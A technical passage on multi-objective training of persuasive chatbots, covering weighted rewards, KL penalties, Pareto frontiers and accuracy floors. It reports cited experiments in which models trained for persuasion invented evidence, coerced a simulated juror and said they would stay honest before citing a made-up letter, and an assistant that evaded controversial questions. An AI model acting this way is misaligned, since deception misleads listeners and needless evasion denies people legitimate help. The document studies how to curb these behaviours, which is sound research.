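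A complicated relationship between parameters and scores can still produce a straight frontier. Suppose a parameter θ sets the probability of style C to sin²θ, and the model otherwise uses A. Persuasion is then 4 + 6 sin²θ, which rises and falls as θ increases, but every outcome lies on the straight line from A to C. Lu and colleagues cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues for the limitation, but the same survey explains that mixtures remove it.

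Their results could also arise if fixed-weight training failed to find the best policy for its weights. One comparison used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with weights that favoured short and clear answers. Compared with fixed weights, the adjusted reward raised the share of correct answers from 0.778 to 0.790, cut the average length from 676 to 618 tokens (words or pieces of words) and raised clarity from 0.985 to 1.000. If fixed-weight training had found the best policy for its weights, no other policy could have beaten it on every objective, whatever the shape of the frontier, because a policy that did so would also have had a higher weighted sum. The numbers are averages over several versions of each model on test problems, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the fixed-weight run could have reached a higher weighted sum.

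The way the reward was adjusted also suggests that the gain probably came from more effective training, not from reaching a compromise that fixed weights can't select. The whole weighted reward was multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which was larger when the latest update had extended the frontier. This factor was the same for all three objectives, so their relative weights never changed.

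### Deterministic replies and limited models

The convexity result can fail in practice. A developer who wants repeatable answers may have the model always choose the most probable next word. If the model has learned to open with style A 72% of the time, it will then use A every time. Developers often make a milder change, lowering the *temperature*, which also shifts the mix by making probable words even more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales. If the first word settles the style, the 72:28 mix becomes 87:13, with accuracy of 0.92 and persuasion of 4.8.

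A deterministic chatbot can still use different styles in different conversations. Suppose parents open with one of four equally common questions, and each style's scores are the same on all four. The chatbot can answer three of the questions in style A and one in style C. Its average accuracy is then 0.8875 and its average persuasion is 5.5, both better than B's. A dip in the frontier for a single question can therefore mostly disappear when the developer averages over many questions. The dip matters more if the developer insists on treating similar parents the same way.

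A model may also be too small, or too restricted, to learn the mixture. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies simple linear networks that make several predictions from one shared layer. If that layer has fewer units than there are predictions, improving one prediction can worsen another. In one experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 models to predict three torques of a robot arm from a single shared unit, using randomly chosen weights on the three predictions. The results clustered where the model did well on one or two of the predictions, and a large region of balanced solutions stayed empty. Two algorithms that don't use fixed weights reached that region.

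The result doesn't transfer directly to persuasion and accuracy. Hu and colleagues proved that weights can reach the whole frontier of a one-unit network if flipping the signs of some targets can remove all negative correlations between the targets' best linear predictions. This is always possible with two targets, so weights can miss part of the frontier only when there are at least three. Language models are also far more flexible than these networks. But the same general problem could still arise if, for example, a developer can adjust only one "assertiveness" setting, which moves every reply from style A through B to C. No setting gives A to some parents and C to others, so the outcomes follow a curve that dips below the straight line between A and C.

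Hu and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two networks, which makes the attainable region convex again. A chatbot developer could do the same by running two models and sending each conversation to one of them at random. A model that can't represent the mixture is therefore a problem only if the developer insists on a single model at a single setting.

### When the average is the wrong measure

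As with Bold and Cautious, mixing treats parents unequally. In the 72:28 mixture, 28 of every 100 parents get a reply in which 30% of the claims are false, compared with 12% for everyone under style B, assuming that all replies in a style are equally accurate. If the health agency judges the chatbot by its least accurate reply, the mixture gets the score of its less accurate style, 0.70, instead of the average of the two. B scores 0.88, which puts it back on the frontier. Roijers and colleagues also argue that flipping a coin may be ethically inappropriate when a policy decides a patient's treatment.

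The developer can sometimes recover B with a weighted sum by changing the accuracy score. Suppose the agency wants every reply to be at least 85% accurate, and the developer scores each reply 1 if it meets that standard and 0 if it doesn't. The share of replies that pass is an average, so the convexity result still applies. A and B both score 1, so B now dominates A. C scores 0, so B also beats C if the developer values a pass at more than 5 points of persuasion. However, this score doesn't reward accuracy above 85%.

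Another possible measure is *pooled accuracy*, the share of all the chatbot's claims that are true, which gives long replies more weight. In an even mix of A and C, the average accuracy per reply is 0.825. A typical pair of replies has 5.7 true claims out of 6 from A and 15.4 out of 22 from C, so the pooled accuracy is 21.1 out of 28, or 0.754. The 72:28 mix, which matched B's average of 0.88, has a pooled accuracy of 0.80.

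A developer who mixes A and C to reach a pooled accuracy of 0.88 can use C in only 9.6% of conversations, which gives a persuasion of 4.58, compared with 5 for B. Mixing B with the other styles doesn't improve on B either, so B is on the frontier even when the developer can randomise. But maximising a weighted sum of persuasion and pooled accuracy never selects B. For a developer who cares about the total share of false claims, the frontier therefore has a dip that randomising doesn't remove.

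The non-convexity comes from dividing by the number of claims, which differs between styles. The developer can avoid the division by fixing a target accuracy. For a target of 0.88, each reply gets a penalty equal to its number of false claims minus 12% of its total claims. The average penalty is zero or less exactly when pooled accuracy is at least 0.88.

| Style | False claims | 12% of claims | Charge | Persuasion minus μ × charge |
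|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.72 | −0.42 | 4 + 0.42μ |
| B | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 6.60 | 2.64 | 3.96 | 10 − 3.96μ |

Here μ is the penalty per unit of charge, which a Lagrangian method could adjust during training. B scores highest when μ is between about 1.26 and 2.38. The model and its possible replies are unchanged, but B can now maximize a weighted sum because both quantities are averages over replies.

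### Training that gets stuck

The training problem can be non-convex even when the frontier is convex. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters in small steps, and it may stop at a policy that no small step improves, or run out of time. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) attributes the irregular results of weighted sums in a language-model experiment to the "highly nonconvex nature" of the alignment problem, with its billions of parameters. That describes how hard it is to find good policies, not the shape of the frontier. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also looks at the training process. It works out when an update towards a combined reward improves each objective, and proposes a way to adjust the updates when objectives interfere.

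A developer can often detect a stuck run by scoring all the available models using that run's reward weights. At λ = 20, the totals are 23 for A, 22.6 for B and 24 for C, so a run that ends at B has missed a better policy. The same is true of any weighted-sum run that ends at B, because B doesn't have the highest total at any λ.

Gaps between results are harder to interpret. If runs at many weights produce only A and C, the frontier might dip between them, or it might be straight, since the best policy on a straight frontier would jump from one end to the other at λ = 24.

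### Comparing a model with a mixture

A developer can test any trained model against a mixture of two others without training anything new. Take a model M, a more accurate model L and a more persuasive model H. With a for average accuracy and P for persuasion, the share of conversations that H needs in order to match M's accuracy is

$$t=\frac{a_L-a_M}{a_L-a_H}$$

and the mixture's persuasion is

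$$P_{\text{mix}}=(1-t)\,P_L+t\,P_H$$

For B, t is 0.07/0.25 = 0.28, and the mixture's persuasion is 5.68. B reaches only 5, so a developer who cares about averages should use the mixture or keep training B. If more training lifts B above 5.68, the earlier run had stalled below the frontier. If it doesn't, B may lie in a dip in the frontier caused by the model's limits.

The developer should try mixtures of every available pair, because one mixture may lie below M and another above it. A model that lies above the mixtures from every pair has a supporting line, so some weighting selects it from the models tested. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), on balancing performance and fairness in decisions, proves a general version of this result, that randomising extends the frontier only where the frontier of deterministic policies is non-convex.

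The comparison has to use the accuracy measure the agency cares about. If each reply must meet a standard, the developer should first remove any model that breaks it. For pooled accuracy, the developer has to choose t by counting claims, and B then beats the mixture 5 to 4.58.

Measurement error can easily hide a gap of this size. If individual belief shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points and the developer tests each model on 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference between B and the mixture is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.68-point gap. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take about 5,500 people per model.

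## Weighted-sum rewards

The most direct way to train one model for both persuasion and accuracy is to add the two scores. For a reply y in a conversation x, the reward is

$$R_\lambda(x,y)=P(x,y)+\lambda\,a(x,y)$$

where P is the persuasion score, a is the accuracy score, and λ is the number of points of persuasion that the developer would give up for one unit of accuracy. The developer scores each reply on both signals and uses the total as the reward in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This produces one model for one value of λ. To offer a choice of models, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, describe, developers repeat the whole run for each set of weights.

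Each weight needs its own training run, so it helps to choose the weights in a sensible order. Suppose the options are the three reply styles from the last section, A (persuasion 4, accuracy 0.95), B (5, 0.88) and C (10, 0.70). A run with a very low λ should produce C, and one with a very high λ should produce A. A and C tie when λ is 6/0.25 = 24, so the next weight to try is that one. A model with a total reward above 26.8 at this weight would lie above the straight line from A to C, and the developer could then repeat the step between A and the new model and between the new model and C. If the run produces no such model and training has worked properly, no other weight will produce one either.

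*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters to change another model's mind about controversial claims. It rewarded the change in the other model's agreement, added smaller terms for format and quality, and used a KL penalty. The persuasion reward does not depend on whether the arguments are true, but developers who already train persuasive models this way could add an accuracy score to the same sum.

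How persuasion is scored affects what λ means, though. Han and colleagues divide each gain in agreement by the largest gain still possible, so moving a listener from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, as does moving one from 0.8 to 0.9. With a fixed λ, a gain of 0.1 from a nearly convinced listener would therefore offset as much inaccuracy as a gain of 0.4 from a sceptic. A developer who wants the same trade-off between persuasion and accuracy for every listener should use the plain belief shift.

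How much persuasiveness a model gains for a given loss of accuracy also depends on the listener. Han and colleagues trained some models with reinforcement learning alone. On one set of topics, one of these models' effect on the listener used in training rose from 12.8 to 17.4 points, but its effect on a different listener model, Phi-4, fell from 19.4 to 16.3. If the gain doesn't carry over to real people, the developer has given up accuracy without making the model more persuasive to them.

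### What the KL penalty does to the missed compromise

Without a KL penalty, B is never the best style at any λ. To see whether the penalty rescues B, take the formula for the best policy from the last section and fill in the weighted reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(x,y)+\lambda\,a(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward and substituting it into the training objective gives

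$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R_\lambda(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller β makes the growth steeper.

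At λ = 24, B's total is 0.68 below the total that A and C share. With β = 2, its factor is exp(−0.68/2) = 0.71 times theirs. The table gives results for this and some other settings. The last column is the persuasion that a simple mix of A and C would achieve at the same average accuracy.

| Starting shares of A, B, C | β | Final shares | Persuasion | Accuracy | A–C mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
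| Equal | 0.1 | 50%, 0.1%, 50% | 7.00 | 0.825 | 7.00 |
| Equal | 2 | 37%, 26%, 37% | 6.48 | 0.839 | 6.65 |
| Equal | 10 | 34%, 32%, 34% | 6.36 | 0.843 | 6.58 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 2 | 24%, 52%, 24% | 5.97 | 0.853 | 6.32 |

If the starting model uses the styles equally, B can't become the most likely style, because either A or C always has a higher total. With β = 2, B's probability is at most about 28% for any λ. A stronger penalty preserves more of B's probability only because it keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

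The last row differs because the starting model already gives B the highest probability. A developer who wants B for every parent could therefore fine-tune the model on examples of B, then use a β large enough to keep B the most likely response. At λ = 24 and β = 0.1, B would have to start with about 99.8% of the probability to remain the most likely. This can produce a compromise that no weighting selects, but the fine-tuning selects it, and the weighted reward shifts probability away from it.

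Rescaling the weights also changes the effective strength of the penalty. Many developers use weights that add up to 1, so λ = 24 becomes a weight of 0.04 on persuasion and 0.96 on accuracy. Every reward is then 25 times smaller, and β = 2 has the effect that β = 50 had before. The three styles end up with 33.5%, 33.0% and 33.5%, which means the model has barely learned anything. A developer who tries several such weights with the same β changes both the exchange rate and how far the policy can move.

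With P on a fixed scale, raising λ can never lower the accuracy of the best policy. Suppose one policy is best at λ = 20 and another at λ = 30. Each must score at least as well as the other at its own λ, and adding those two inequalities shows that the second policy is at least as accurate as the first. Actual training runs don't always follow this pattern. In the maths experiments by Lu and colleagues, reducing the fixed weight on correctness from half of the total to a quarter changed the average share of correct answers from 0.832 to 0.837 with one training algorithm, from 0.827 to 0.830 with another and from 0.789 to 0.778 with a third. Perhaps correctness hardly conflicted with the other two goals, brevity and clarity.

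### Persuading a simulated juror

Wei and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a weighted sum of persuasion and accuracy. They used records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, training on 1,121 cases and testing on the other 100. A small Qwen3 model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so another model could check the prosecutor's claims against it, which is much easier than checking them against the web.

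They first rewarded only the rise in the juror's probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, 100 training steps raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model, out of a possible 0.90. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and nearly every game contained at least one. Against a neutral juror, who began at 50%, invented claims appeared in 73% of games.

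In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the prosecutor's first argument left the juror at 45%. In the next round, the prosecutor made up a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list of evidence, and pubs had no surveillance cameras at the time. The trained models also made up more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had never had in training.

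An analysis of 8,800 games by Wei and colleagues helps explain why training favoured invention. After adjusting for case difficulty, prompt and model, they found that inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief. Some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with it. The reward treated both kinds equally, so the policy could learn whichever it found first.

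Inventing evidence probably worked better on the juror than it would on people, because the juror's instructions described any evidence the prosecutor revealed as "always true". This gave the juror little reason to question the video, which a person might have found ridiculous. But people in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues were poor at noticing false claims, and most false claims are more plausible than this one.

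#### Adding a penalty

The researchers then subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditing model found:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_{k=1}^{11}x_k$$

Here μ_0 and μ_3 are the juror's probabilities of guilt before and after the three rounds, r_f is the formatting score, and x_k is 1 if strategy k appears anywhere in the game. Of the 11 strategies, four distort the facts (such as false information and rumours) and seven are coercive (such as threats and impersonating an authority).

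All the penalised models also had a prompt that defined the permitted and forbidden strategies. Some had a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For this, GPT-5.4-mini played the prosecutor in 200 of the training cases, and the researchers kept the 614 games in which the auditing model found no misaligned strategy. The results after 200 steps were:

| Prosecutor | Clean demonstrations | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
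|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 4 billion | From GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion | None | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 8 billion | From GPT-5.4-mini | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty worked, but it removed much of the gain in persuasion. Training on belief shift alone had raised persuasion by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, although those runs started from a simpler prompt. With the demonstrations, the small models reached trade-offs between persuasion and accuracy comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In the stolen bag case, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty and given demonstrations argued from the listed evidence, and the juror's belief was at 82% after two rounds.

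The KL penalty is unlikely to explain why the demonstrations helped. At face value, its strength of only 0.01 means that a reward difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds between two replies by e³⁰, or about ten trillion, so the penalty could hardly have kept the model near its starting point. The demonstrations probably helped because reinforcement learning can only reinforce arguments that the model tries, and they gave it good honest arguments to try. Clean games written by the small models themselves offered little lasting benefit, which fits this explanation.

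The effect of the demonstrations didn't last without the penalty. Before reinforcement learning, the prompt and the GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations together cut misaligned strategies by 45.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. When training then rewarded only belief shift, the models soon returned to forbidden strategies, though they remained somewhat better than models without demonstrations. One model given only the prompt wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then cited a threatening letter that wasn't in the evidence.

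Teaching the prosecutor to recognise invented claims didn't solve the problem either. The models had become worse at judging whether these claims were true as training on belief shift went on, so the researchers added a second training task in which the model labelled claims from the case as true or false. Its accuracy on invented claims became almost perfect, but it used about as many misaligned strategies as before. This isn't very surprising, since training still rewarded it for making those claims. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies but didn't much improve the model's ability to spot invented claims.

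#### What the price of 0.3 buys

With a penalty of 0.3, a misaligned strategy increases the reward if it adds more than 30 percentage points to the juror's belief. If honest argument brings a juror to 80%, an invented confession can add at most 20 points, so it lowers the reward. If honest argument brings the juror only to 20% and the confession would bring them to 95%, the confession adds 75 points, a net gain of 45 after the penalty. The best policy under this reward would therefore invent evidence mainly when the real evidence is weak, which is when a false conviction is most likely.

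The penalty is also the same for one invented claim as for six, because x_k can only be 0 or 1. Once the prosecutor has made up a witness, making up a document adds no further penalty. This may partly explain why distortion proved harder to reduce than coercion, although distortion may also have been more useful. Penalizing each invented claim separately would fix this, and the auditing model already counts them.

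Most of the fall in misaligned strategies came from coercive ones, such as threats, which can be accurate, so the overall percentages are a poor measure of how much more accurate the arguments became. The auditing model's instructions for finding false information also exclude unjustified conclusions drawn from real evidence, so a prosecutor could treat weak evidence as proof of guilt without it counting as false information.

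Wei and colleagues also tested only one penalty besides zero. The frontiers they plot connect models from different training steps and starting points, so they don't show what a penalty of 0.1 or 0.5 would do, or whether there is a dip between the results. A good next step would be to run the experiment at several penalties. This would take fairly little compute, as the researchers used six graphics processors to train each model and run its juror and auditor.

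The main pattern seems robust within simulations. It held for a 14-billion-parameter model and when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror in the tests. In a check of 30 games, people agreed with 95% of the auditing model's verdicts, but they could see the verdicts as they reviewed them, which makes agreement easier. No human listeners took part in the persuasion.

### Penalising false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model on their measure of belief misalignment, which records whether a listener moves towards or away from the truth. The model played a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 9,700 examples and tested it on 2,400 others. The reinforcement-learning runs began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The main results, with standard deviations, were:

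| Model or training method | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered data | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| KTO, maximise task reward | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| KTO, minimise deception | 0.39 ± 0.27 | 0.28 ± 0.20 |
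| KTO, both | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.20 |
| REINFORCE, minimise deception | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.20 ± 0.17 |
| PPO, minimise deception | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

Task reward measures how well the conversation turned out for the seller, so it is a rough stand-in for belief shift. The misalignment scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1, where lower is better. KTO, REINFORCE and PPO are training algorithms.

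The paper's best-known figure is a 77.6% reduction in deception for the PPO model relative to the instruction-tuned Llama. That run is named only for minimising deception, so the figure isn't clear evidence for a weighted sum. The model's task reward was 0.40, which is 23% lower than after supervised fine-tuning, although Abdulhai and colleagues say the result involved no significant sacrifice.

Only one run is named for both goals, and it performed almost the same as the KTO run for deception alone. The KTO run that aimed to maximise task reward ended up with less of it than the model had before reinforcement learning, so the training was evidently not working well, and the comparison is weak evidence about the trade-off. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered data beat the combined run on both measures. As in the maths experiments, this suggests that training missed the best policy for its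 weights, though chance or the KL penalty could also have contributed. For a developer with a modest budget, filtering the training data looks like a better first step than the combined reward.

If the wide standard deviations describe the spread across 2,400 separate conversations, each average has a standard error of about 0.005, and the gaps in task reward are far too large to be chance. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, since a second PPO run might give different results. The spread also matters to buyers. On a scale that starts at 0, an average of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.21 means that most conversations scored very low and a minority scored much higher, so the average understates how badly the buyers in that minority were misled.

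Asking the model to be honest was less reliable in this setting. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's misalignment score rose from 0.68 with ordinary instructions to 0.75 when the prompt told it to be honest. However, an instruction to use accurate arguments did help in the conspiracy-theory experiment by Costello and colleagues.

### The precedent of helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers have more experience with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of human comparisons collected at the AI company Anthropic. In one, people asked for ordinary help and chose the better reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the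 other, so a model that had learned to recognise helpfulness tended to give higher scores to the more harmful reply.

Training one reward model on both sets worked much better. The model learned to favour help with ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and assistants trained with it were very helpful and much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone. The proportion of each kind of data acts as the weight, although this isn't strictly a weighted sum of two rewards. Larger reward models did better on both sets and were less sensitive to that proportion.

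However, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported later that year that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. The harmlessness signal caused this, because the people comparing replies had rewarded evasion.

Anthropic's researchers fixed this by replacing the harmlessness signal. They wrote roughly ten principles and had a model criticise and revise its own replies using them. For reinforcement learning, a model then judged which of two replies better followed a principle, while human comparisons still supplied the helpfulness signal. The resulting assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness and explained their objections instead of dodging the question. The judges in that test were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally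 harmless replies, which somewhat favoured the new method. Changing the weight on the old signal would only have made the assistant more or less evasive. A chatbot for a vaccine campaign would have the same problem if its accuracy score gave full marks to replies with no checkable claims, and changing λ wouldn't fix it.

More recent results suggest that the frontier for these two goals bulges a long way outward. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on one dataset in several ways:

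| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Both, with their method | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Their method combines the directions in which the two goals would push the model's parameters, after rescaling them so that neither dominates. The results show what one model can achieve, although the method isn't a weighted sum of rewards. To match the resulting model's harmlessness of 7.92 with a mixture, a developer would use the helpfulness-only model in 21% of conversations and the harmlessness-only model in the rest. The mixture's helpfulness would be −3.75, more than 11 points lower than the single model's. Even the model before reinforcement learning has a helpfulness of 2.33, compared with 0.39 for a mixture with the same harmlessness. Li and colleagues also tested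 Safe RLHF, which sets a limit on harm instead of a weight.

### How far the precedent carries over

Helpfulness and harmlessness can go together well mainly because they usually matter in different conversations. Suppose a developer measures helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on dangerous ones, each from 0 to 1. A model that always complies scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and a model that always refuses scores the reverse. A model that can tell the requests apart scores 1 on both. Some requests are ambiguous, so the two goals still conflict a little, but a model that understands requests better can reduce the conflict.

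Persuasion and accuracy conflict within a single reply. If a parent asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe, an invented story about a neighbour's daughter may make the answer more persuasive, but it also makes it less accurate. A better understanding of the question doesn't remove this conflict, because the story would be false in any conversation. A more capable model might have more real evidence to draw on and rely less on the story, but that is different from learning when to refuse.

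The size of the conflict does vary between conversations, and a weighted sum will exploit this. Imagine two equally large groups of listeners. The honest case is strong for one group and weak for the other, and the model can either stay honest or embellish:

| Listeners | Honest reply | Embellished reply | λ at which honesty wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case | Persuasion 10, accuracy 0.95 | Persuasion 11, accuracy 0.75 | Above 5 |
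| Weak case | Persuasion 2, accuracy 0.95 | Persuasion 8, accuracy 0.75 | Above 30 |

At any λ between 5 and 30, the best policy is honest with the first group and embellishes for the second. It averages 9 for persuasion and 0.85 for accuracy. Choosing at random between always being honest and always embellishing gives a persuasion of only 7.75 at the same accuracy. So this frontier also bulges outward, and on a chart it looks as encouraging as the one for helpfulness and harmlessness.

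However, a helpful and harmless assistant learns to refuse dangerous requests, as its developer wanted, while the persuader learns to make false claims only to the people it has the least honest reason to persuade. To prevent that with a weighted sum, the developer has to know that λ must be above 30 and set it accordingly. For a listener for whom the honest case is even weaker, λ would have to be higher.

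## Constraints that set a floor on accuracy

In the last example, the developer had to know that λ must be above 30 to keep the model honest with both groups of listeners. With an accuracy floor, the developer names the accuracy instead, and training searches for the weight that delivers it. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[P]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[a]\ge a_0$$

P and a are a reply's persuasion and accuracy scores, and a₀ is the accuracy floor. Both averages run over all conversations and replies, so individual replies can score below a₀. Developers normally keep the KL penalty too, but the formula omits it to make the method easier to follow.

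### One round of training

The standard method moves the constraint into the objective. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[P]+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[a]-a_0\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0$$

For any given λ, the term λa₀ is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary training on the weighted sum P + λa. But λ, now a *multiplier*, changes as training goes on:

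$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(a_0-\hat a)\big)$$

where â is the average accuracy of the latest replies and η is a step size. Suppose the floor is 0.85, η is 20 and λ currently stands at 20. One round then goes like this:

1. The model writes replies to a batch of conversations.
2. The persuasion scorer and the claim checker score each reply.
3. Each reply gets the reward P + 20a.
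4. The reinforcement-learning algorithm makes replies with high rewards more probable.
5. The program compares the batch's average accuracy with the floor. If the average is 0.80, λ rises by 20 × 0.05 = 1, to 21. If it is 0.90, λ falls to 19.

The next round uses the new λ. If accuracy stays above the floor for long enough, λ reaches zero and the model trains on persuasion alone until accuracy drops below the floor again.

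A health agency would find it easier to judge whether 85% accuracy is enough than whether one unit of accuracy is worth 24 points of belief shift. The floor also doesn't depend on the units of the persuasion score. If the developer doubled every persuasion score, the right multiplier would double and the chosen policy would stay the same.

### The same policies that a weighted sum finds

The three reply styles from before are A (persuasion 4, accuracy 0.95), B (5, 0.88) and C (10, 0.70). With a floor of 0.85 on average accuracy, the most persuasive policy uses A in 60% of conversations and C in 40%. It averages 0.85 on accuracy and 6.4 on persuasion. Using B every time also meets the floor, but its persuasion is only 5.

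The Lagrangian gives the same answer. At a floor of 0.85, A scores 4 + 0.10λ, B scores 5 + 0.03λ and C scores 10 − 0.15λ. For any λ, no policy that meets the floor can have a persuasion above the highest of these scores, because the policy's own score is its persuasion plus a bonus for any spare accuracy. This upper limit is lowest at λ = 24, where A and C both score 6.4 and B scores 5.72. The best policy's persuasion is also 6.4, so the *duality gap*, the difference between the lowest limit and the best policy's persuasion, is zero. If the model had to use one style for everyone, the best it could do would be B's 5, and the gap would be 1.4.

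*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero in general when policies can randomise, scores are bounded and at least one policy scores strictly above the floor (*Slater's condition*). The proof uses the same mixing argument as before. For example, an even mix of the best policies for floors of 0.80 and 0.90 meets a floor of 0.85, with persuasion halfway between theirs.

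Floors and weights therefore "trace the same Pareto front", as Paternain and colleagues put it. A floor on average accuracy doesn't reach B, because B isn't on the frontier when the model can mix A and C. The floor does add control along the flat edge between A and C, where a weighted sum jumps from one end to the other. Moving the floor from 0.85 to 0.86 changes the target mix from 60:40 to 64:36 and lowers persuasion by 0.24 points.

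Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap stays small if the networks can approximate every policy closely. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when the agent found the best route for the current multiplier in each round. It grew when the researchers made the agent treat larger blocks of the map as a single location, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful route.

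### Why the multiplier swings

Training has trouble landing on the 60:40 mix. Suppose each round finds the best policy for the current λ, with a floor of 0.85 and a step size of 20:

| Round | λ | Best policy | Accuracy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | C | 0.70 | +3 |
| 2 | 26.5 | A | 0.95 | −2 |
| 3 | 24.5 | A | 0.95 | −2 |
| 4 | 22.5 | C | 0.70 | +3 |
| 5 | 25.5 | A | 0.95 | −2 |

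After round 5, λ is back at 23.5 and the cycle repeats. Over the five rounds, training produces A three times and C twice, which is exactly the right mix. But the developer deploys a single model, which is either A or C depending on when training stops.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual guarantees for this kind of training apply only to a mixture of all the models produced during training. To use the guarantee, a developer would have to store all of these models and pick one at random for each conversation, and some of them might fall far below the accuracy floor.

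Smaller training steps don't necessarily help. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple example in which one variable is adjusted to raise a product and the other to lower it. Simultaneous gradient steps make them circle the solution and drift away from it. In the simplest case, with a step size of 0.1, they are 64% further from the solution after 100 steps than at the start.

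A KL penalty reduces the swings, because the best policy then changes gradually with λ. If the model starts with equal shares of the three styles and the penalty strength is 0.1, the 60:40 mix is the best policy at λ = 24.16. The multiplier settles there if the step size is below about 13, but keeps swinging if the step size is 20. Li, Ju and Shroff note that the penalty alone doesn't guarantee that the final model converges. Their algorithm first makes a trial update to the policy and the multiplier, then uses the trial values to compute the real update. They prove that its final model reaches the best solution if the policy can be any distribution over replies, and gets close if the policy is a neural network.

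### Floors that select B

A health agency might reject even a stable 60:40 mix, because it sends C to 40 of every 100 parents and its pooled accuracy is only 77%. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent problem in safety training "safety compensation". In its example, one reply has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5. The average, −2.5, is below the limit of zero, although the second reply is unsafe.

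A per-reply floor prevents an accurate reply from making up for an inaccurate one. The developer can apply a fixed penalty to every reply with accuracy below 0.85. As with the earlier pass-or-fail score, B is the best choice if the penalty exceeds 5 points of persuasion. If the agency can tolerate failures in 10% of replies, the best policy uses B in 90% of conversations and C in 10%, with an average persuasion of 5.5.

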